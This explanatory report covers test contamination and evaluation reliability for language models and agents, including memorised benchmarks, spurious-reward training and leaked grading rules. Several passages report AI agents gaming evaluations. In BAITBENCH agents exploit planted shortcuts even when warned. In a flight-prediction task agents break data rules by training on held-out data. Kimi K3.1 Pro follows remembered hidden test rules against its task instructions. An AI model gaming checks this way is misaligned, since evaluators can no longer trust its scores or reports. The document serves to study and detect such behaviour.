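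New questions provide a better baseline, since a model can't have memorised them. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance from five textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned the steps of a solution, then wrote a question to fit it, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the result. Human experts found 3 wrong answers in a sample of 100 machine-learning questions and none in 102 finance questions.

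Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden options much less often on these questions than on three older benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly, which must have been due to patterns in the options. The older benchmarks may have more predictable options, such as evenly spaced numbers, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

### When the gap closes

Developers might try to suppress memorisation that inflates a model's score, but closing the score gap does not necessarily prove that they have succeeded. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show why in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B without any GSM8K test questions to get a clean model, then trained a copy of it further on 660 of the 1,319 test questions. Several existing methods try to make such a contaminated model behave like the clean one by changing how it chooses its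 next token.

The usual measure compares the two models' average scores. Suppose the clean model solves one question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while the treated model does the reverse. Both average 50%, so the gap is zero, but the treated model differs from the clean model by 60 percentage points on each question.

Something similar happened with a method called LNE-blocking, which reduced the gap between the models' averages from 32 points to 2. But when Hou and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and compared the models question by question, the average difference was still 19 points, down from 38. The method had suppressed some answers too much and others too little, and these errors mostly cancelled in the averages. A third measure keeps the many questions the clean model rarely solves from dominating the average. On that measure, the difference fell only from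 33 points to 29.

Errors can cancel between an old test and a new one, just as they can between the treated model and its clean twin that Hou and colleagues compared. If memorised answers add 5 points to a model's old score and easier questions add 5 points to its new score, the gap is zero, but both scores are 5 points too high as measures of how well the model solves problems of the original difficulty.

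### How long a test stays useful

A test can become less reliable even if no model trains on its questions. Each time researchers adjust a model in response to its test score, they use a little information about the test. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean until one seems to be linked to acne.

Feldman et al. (2019) cite a known result in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that testing k models on the same n yes-or-no questions can inflate scores, in the worst case, by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For example, someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every set that scores below 50%, and combine them all by majority vote. The combined answers would score about 60% on this test and about 50%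 on any other. Feldman et al. prove that the worst case is milder when questions have more possible answers.

Researchers rarely behave like this, and the damage in practice seems small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined over 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one test set, while a second set, used only once, determined the winner. Recht and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces too narrow a range of models to exploit a test set by chance.

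These results concern models that never trained on the test questions. Language models are a harder case because they may have trained on them. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. One proposed fix is to keep adding questions that current models get wrong, but Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*).

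Keeping a test private seems the obvious protection. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models, and measure this with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

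By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. But the formula for the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so it treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is 0.78, but with the actual number of questions it would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, out of five. The finding that nearly half are highly saturated therefore depends heavily on the formula.

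The result on privacy is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also different from memorisation, because models can saturate a private test by learning to do the task, even if keeping it private stopped them from memorising the answers. Age and the number of questions predicted saturation more consistently, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

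Keeping a test private is also hard. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They kept some problems back in case the others leaked, and promised to publish everything by June 2025. Models trained after that date may have seen GSM1k, as they may have seen any public benchmark.

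## Qwen and MATH-500: gains from meaningless rewards

Contamination can also mislead researchers about training methods. In 2025, researchers found that a Qwen model improved greatly on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 after training that rewarded its answers at random. One proposed explanation was that the model had memorised the test.

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, for example 16, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the version these studies used, called GRPO, the size of the push depends on an answer's advantage:

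advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a coin flip decides each reward, right and wrong answers both have an expected advantage of zero, so the model should learn nothing about which answers are right.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of the problems before this training.

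| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding the wrong answers may still have encouraged mostly correct working, because they were mistakes the model itself often made and many were close to the right answer. This explanation does not apply to rewards given by coin flip, which are unrelated to the model's answer.

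Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even Qwen gained less on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But each AIME set has only 30 questions, so ten points is about three questions.

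### Completing half a question

*Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen had memorised MATH-500 by showing models only the first part of each question. One question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and then correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

The table shows how often two models exactly reproduced the rest of a question after seeing the first 60%.

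| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems and 2.0% of LiveMathBench problems when shown the same partial questions. Llama's figures were 2.4% and 1.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many MATH-500 questions with their answers.

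It doesn't explain why Qwen solved only 49.4% of the full questions before the extra training. The prompt is part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the question was wrapped in the official chat template, a fixed text that marks the user's turn. Training with random rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without the template. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt, whether the model recalls the answers or works them out.

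### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate questions that no model could have memorised. It builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

The answer to one five-step problem is about 8,586.000365. Models rarely get every decimal of such an answer right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the right answer b, the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

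r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

An answer of 8,586 earns almost 1, and 8,587 earns about 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, then tested it on the remaining 300 of each length. With correct rewards, it improved steadily until it scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. When they inverted the rewards, so that better answers received lower rewards, performance collapsed.

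Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the RandomCalculation experiments changed the training questions, the reward scale and the type of problem, as well as using new problems. A habit that helps with competition problems might do little for long calculations with decimals.

### A style of working the model already had

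Shao and colleagues propose that the training helps by making the model write code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28% of the answers without code. (One of the paper's tables gives 35%, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

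To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which may help explain why the Llama models did not benefit. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

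When Shao and colleagues instead rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping, as expected. But the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the only cause. They suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

The model stayed accurate on familiar questions with changed numbers, which a stored answer can't explain. But Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of the solutions Qwen produced from partial questions, so a prompt that encourages code could also help the model recall a stored solution. Repeating the Python experiment on new questions of similar difficulty would better separate the effect of code from that of memory.

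### Why coin flips have any effect

Neither account explains why random rewards should push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can change a token's probability in one round, typically to 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write, including Python and memorised answers.

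Without clipping, Shao and colleagues saw no reliable gain from random rewards, though some runs improved by chance. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that the model often improved with clipping turned off.

They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G sampled answers are right, random rewards reduce the right answers' total reward, measured relative to the group's average, by a mean of n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, that reduction is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. However, correct rewards would have given the right answers the same amount, so random rewards leave no signal on average. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

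Chen and colleagues also report that random rewards raised a Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before unclipped training became unstable. The model had been trained on the outputs of a stronger one. They treat this result as evidence against contamination as the explanation, but note that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much.

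### Gains without a leak

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by testing on newly generated arithmetic questions. They took two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. Each copy wrote a set of answers, which the researchers rewarded at random. They then trained each copy on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

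| Answers written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the sampled answers can't be the whole explanation. But the results varied greatly. In the second row, the best run accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average.

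Another experiment used random tokens in place of the training questions but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Random tokens contain no mathematics to learn from, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

*Mirage or Method* (2025) also concludes that such gains don't require contamination, and that the fit between a model's existing abilities and the task predicts them better than contamination does. None of this shows how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

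### Changes inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while the perplexity of the full text of question and answer rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

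They then treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. To find where the change had happened, they restored the original weights of the neurons in layers 18 to 20.

| Test | After training | Layers 18–20 restored | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, "leaked" questions | 98% | 86% | 78% |
| MinervaMath, "leaked" questions | 88% | 72% | 50% |
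| LiveMathBench | 70% | 70% | – |

Restoring these layers undid more than half of the gain on the MATH-500 questions and did not affect results on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues use as their clean test. They conclude that the layers trigger retrieval of memorised answers.

The way they chose the questions weakens this conclusion. A question that the model newly solved by writing Python would also count as leaked. The MATH-500 group was supposed to contain questions the original model got wrong, but it got 78% of them right when retested, so many of the first errors were probably due to chance or to the test settings. The conclusion also fits poorly with the MinervaMath results. Restoring the layers had a larger effect there than on MATH-500, yet Qwen completed only one of the 272 MinervaMath questions in Wu and colleagues' test. Either MinervaMath's answers leaked in a form that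 this test misses, or the layers matter for more than memorised answers.

Yan and colleagues also built an audit that weakens 50 neurons only when a probe classifies a question as leaked. It acted on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. The probe never triggered on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the unchanged scores there aren't evidence of whether those neurons matter for clean questions. A separate experiment gives better evidence because it changed neurons without using the probe. The changes had no consistent effect on clean questions but moved accuracy on contaminated tests by about four points in either direction.

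### A baseline for memorisation

A model can also complete text it has never seen, if the ending is predictable. When Wu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 word for word and Llama3.1-8B completed 3, although neither could have trained on them. A completion rate is therefore evidence of memorisation only insofar as it exceeds the rate for comparable unseen text.

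In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

| Length of ending | Seen passages reproduced | Baseline from unseen passages |
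|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones. A study that tested only the seen passages would have counted all of its matches as memorisation. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only one supposedly unseen ending, which turned out to be in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They score each passage by the probability the model gives to its ending, then calculate

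p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

If 49 of 5,000 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage being tested, p is 50/5,001, or about 1%. A small p supports memorisation, but a large one doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might still get the model to reproduce the text.

The unseen passages must resemble the seen ones. AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are imperfect controls for MATH-500, since their questions may be harder to predict. But Llama's 3.8% on MATH-500 suggests that the endings of those questions aren't easy to guess either, and the gap between that and Qwen's 54.6% is too large for small differences in predictability to explain. An ideal control would be new problems written to match MATH, as GSM1k's were written to match GSM8K.

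### Leaking test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a model has seen by planting test questions in its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had learned nothing general from the copies.

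Recall was also fragile. When the models chose tokens more randomly, the scores of heavily contaminated ones fell by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can make a model lose the rest of a memorised solution. These models had at most 344 million weights and could solve almost no problems unless the test had leaked into their training data. A larger model might combine partial memories with real ability.

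*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of leaking six benchmarks into the fine-tuning data of a more capable model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding three copies of each benchmark raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, compared with training on a similar amount of clean data. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. The model still failed most of the AIME questions it had trained on, so a model can train on an answer without reliably giving it later.

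In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data and kept 950 from each out. They also varied how strongly training rewarded confident predictions. As they increased this reward, accuracy on the added questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to about 38 points, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. Since only 5% of the questions were added, even a 38-point rise on them would raise the overall score by less than two points, so a small leak that is obvious when researchers score the leaked questions separately can barely show in the total.

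The same approach could directly test whether contamination explains Qwen's gains. Researchers would train two identical models, except that one's training data would include MATH-500, and then train both further with random rewards. If memorisation explains the gains, only the model already trained on MATH-500 should improve on it.

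## Test questions and hidden grading rules inside the training data

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its widely used coding benchmark. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the solutions during training and that many of the tests were faulty.

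### Leaked fixes and faulty tests

Each of the 500 problems comes from a bug report or request that a programmer has since resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see.

Software engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gives, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

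About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If these were impossible to solve, a model that had seen no solutions could score at most 83.6%. This limit may partly explain why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

A faulty test lowers scores by failing a model that has solved the problem, while a leaked solution can raise them by letting a model pass a problem it couldn't have solved itself. They need different remedies, since correcting the tests would not remove the leak, and new problems could have faulty tests too.

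The two faults can also combine, because a model may pass an unfair test only if it has memorised something about the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that was not explicitly mentioned in the problem description. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who had read Django's release notes would know that too, so this does not prove that the model had seen the benchmark problem.

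To look for leaks more directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. Given a short hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the hint.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. Opus quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the official fix deleted those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, where any model working on the problem could read them.

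OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. It doesn't say how many, so we can't tell how much of an 80% score comes from memory. It recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for which no model could reproduce a complete official fix.

### Letting a model write past its answer

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test for leaked test questions in four public base models from Chinese companies. A base model has finished its main training on predicting text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples followed by a benchmark question. The testing software normally stops a model once it has answered, but the researchers turned this off. The models kept writing, often adding more questions and answers in the same format, and the researchers searched this extra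 text for other questions from the same test set.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, then wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". The prompt contained no part of those four problems, whereas the test that exposed Qwen's memorisation of MATH-500 gave the model the first part of each question. Guessing is therefore a much less plausible explanation here.

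The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options and the official answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing, but did not count paraphrases or equivalent programs written differently. The table gives the share of questions that leaked.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
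|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 448 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande matches are probably false positives. The benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide which of them always gets the "easier" cases in one sentence and the "harder" cases in the other. A model given one twin can write the other without having seen it in training, which would explain why all four models have nearly the same match rate.

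A rate of zero does not prove that the test questions were absent from a model's training data. The strict rule can miss a leak even when the model has memorised the questions. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, but its official solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution. The method also works best if the model has memorised the questions in the order of the original file. A model trained on copies scattered over many web pages might memorise each question but not reproduce them one after another.

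### Giving no credit for leaked questions

To measure how much a score depends on leaked questions, the researchers define an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked question as wrong:

Anti-Hack score = questions answered correctly that did not leak ÷ all questions

These are the averages over all 20 benchmarks in the study.

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
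| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and DeepSeek rises from last to second. The averages include WinoGrande, so each model also loses between 0.49 and 0.63 points for matches that don't indicate a leak. For DeepSeek, that is a third of its total 1.47-point loss.

A bigger problem is that a model might have solved many of the leaked questions without the leak. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, of which 158 leaked, so its Anti-Hack score is 6/164, or 3.7%. We can learn almost nothing from that score about how well it can program. We can also use the published figures to calculate ERNIE's accuracy separately on leaked and unleaked questions.

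| Test | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 92% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76.1% | 50.2% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it had not reproduced. DeepSeek, which reproduced none, scored 95.8% on the whole test, so the questions are easy for models like these. The leak seems to have mattered much more on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE scored 50.2% on the questions it had not reproduced, close to the 47.5 to 50.9% that the other three models scored on the full test. But the questions ERNIE did not reproduce may also have been in its training data, and they may be easier or harder than the ones it did.

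The new ranking is therefore poor evidence that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models. On the 11 benchmarks where every model reproduced fewer than 5% of the questions, ERNIE has the highest average original score, 83.7, compared with 79.5 to 80.7 for the others. Undetected leaks could have raised that average too. The Anti-Hack score is best read as a cautious lower estimate of the model's real ability, and measuring how much higher that ability is would require new questions.

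### Rules that only the grader knows

Test material can also enter a model during post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands on a computer.

The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training Kimi K3, its model from July 2026 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). For *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker tested both models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with hidden tests. According to the summary in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When a task file was edited to contradict such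 a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

The researchers who tested the base models repeated this experiment with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that the model could not have read in the task or found while working on it. In a second version, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had been given.

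| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task normally | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The 14.3% is a share of tasks and the original 23.3% is a share of attempts, so they aren't directly comparable. Nine tasks against one is a small sample. But if the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

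A model can sometimes guess a hidden rule. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are a standard part of harmony teaching, so the model may have supplied the usual ones. In another task, on measuring radioactivity in food, the model identified a physical reason to add a correction to its calculation, then rejected the correction on the mistaken grounds that its instructions prohibited it. This is harder to explain as a sensible guess, because the model acted against its own reasoning.

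In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biotechnology company LatchBio searched 2,544 of K3's runs for phrases such as "the grader" and "reference solution". K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, and did so even when the task never mentioned a grader. Keyword counts are crude, but they suggest that K3 also speculates often about how its work will be graded. It rarely named the actual hidden rules, though, so speculation alone doesn't seem to be enough for a model to come up with them.

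The difference probably arose in the later training, since K3.1 Pro is built on K3, but we don't know how. The model might have read the test files, or it might have learned the rules by trial and error if its training rewarded it for passing the same tests.

### Familiar tasks with small changes

MaxxBench (2026), by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, tests whether agents can adapt when a familiar task changes. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and changed a requirement or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the official solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the changed tasks.

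*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar falls for two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell by 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The altered tasks might simply be harder, which is also a problem with GSM1k and the rebuilt ImageNet. An extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, even if it has never seen the original task. The drops in the two models' scores differ by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks. This difference is not evidence that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does, although Kimi is the model that stated hidden rules on Terminal-Bench.

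Examining the failures would help identify their cause. If an agent ignores the new requirement and produces a solution that would have passed the old tests, it probably relied on memory or habit. If its solution would have failed the old tests too, the cause is more likely greater difficulty or bad luck. Researchers could also measure how much difficulty the changes add by giving both versions to programmers who have seen neither.

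This objection applies less to Schaeffer and Räuker's approach of editing a task so that it contradicts a remembered rule, because the old rule predicts the specific mistake the model makes.

### Agents that can see some of the tests

Even without a leak in its training data, an agent can also score well for the wrong reason if it can see some of the tests and adjust its work until they pass. Researchers can measure this by keeping other tests hidden and comparing the two scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that SpecBench (Zhao et al., 2026) found that the gap between these scores grows with the size of the task on long coding tasks. Some of that growth may come from ordinary mistakes, because larger programs also contain more behaviour that the visible tests don't cover.

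In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts on purpose. They gave agents tables of artificial data and told them to build a model that predicts a target value as accurately as possible on a public test set. A hidden test set with the shortcut removed showed whether the improvement was real.

In one task, the rows come from different sources, such as devices, and the target depends on measured features and a fixed offset for each device. Suppose the features predict 20, but one device always reads 5 too high. An agent can average that device's values in the training data and predict 25, which is right on the public test because the same devices appear there. The hidden test has only new devices, whose offsets can't be found in the training data. In another task, the public test contains near copies of training rows. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so no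 legitimate method can reliably do better than 50%.

Two language models judged whether each agent had engaged in reward hacking, which means raising its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. They found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs, averaged over seven agents. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated devices, 72.5% on the one with near copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. For the two tasks with numerical targets, the median gap between the public and hidden errors was 1.005 in runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts.

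Whether using the device average counts as cheating depends on the agent's instructions. In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for the best public score. Using a device's past readings would be reasonable if the same devices were going to appear again. In the other half, the prompt explicitly warned against leaks, duplicates and repeated sources, so using the average was harder to justify. The rate was still 54.0% with the warning, compared with 60.2% without it.

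Instructions worked better in a study of 13 agents by Chen et al. (2026), which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite. Explicitly telling the agents not to use the public test labels mostly stopped them from exploiting those labels. Copying labels may be easier to recognise as forbidden than averaging a device's past readings, which looks like ordinary modelling.

A hidden test set doesn't catch every broken rule either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. The agents were allowed to train it on flights from 2005 and check it on flights from 2006. The researchers then scored it on a hidden test set of a million other flights from 2006, measuring the chance that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time. In 10 of 312 runs, the finished program broke the data rules, for example by training on the 2006 flights meant only for checking. Those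 10 runs included the seven highest hidden scores. The highest was 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770.

The extra training data helped on the hidden flights because both came from the same year. No agent had seen the hidden test, so the scores on it did measure accuracy on 2006 flights, but they didn't measure what an agent could achieve within the rules. When the researchers tested the programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained.

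### Ways to detect a leak, and what they miss

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews methods for detecting test questions in training data. Each method depends on something that outsiders often lack, or misses certain kinds of leak.

| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for long word sequences from the test | The training data | Paraphrases |
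| Measure whether the model finds test questions unusually probable | Token probabilities and comparable unseen text | Text seen only once or a few times |
| Compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders | Token probabilities and a fixed published order | Paraphrases, reordered copies, questions seen one at a time |
| Put a unique marker, called a canary string, in the test files | Planning before publication | Copies without the marker |

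The order test has the clearest statistical basis. If the questions are independent and there was no leak, the published order is no more likely than any other order to be the one the model rates most probable. The chance that the model would rate it above all of 99 random orders is then 1 in 100.

Methods based on probability are harder to interpret. Duan et al. tested several on Pythia models, whose training data are public, and found that they barely beat guessing. Some other studies reported better results, but the texts their models had seen were older than the ones they hadn't. Das et al. showed that a classifier could often distinguish the two groups using only the text, without the language model. Here again, the success of a baseline guesser shows that a test has measured something other than whether the model had seen a text.

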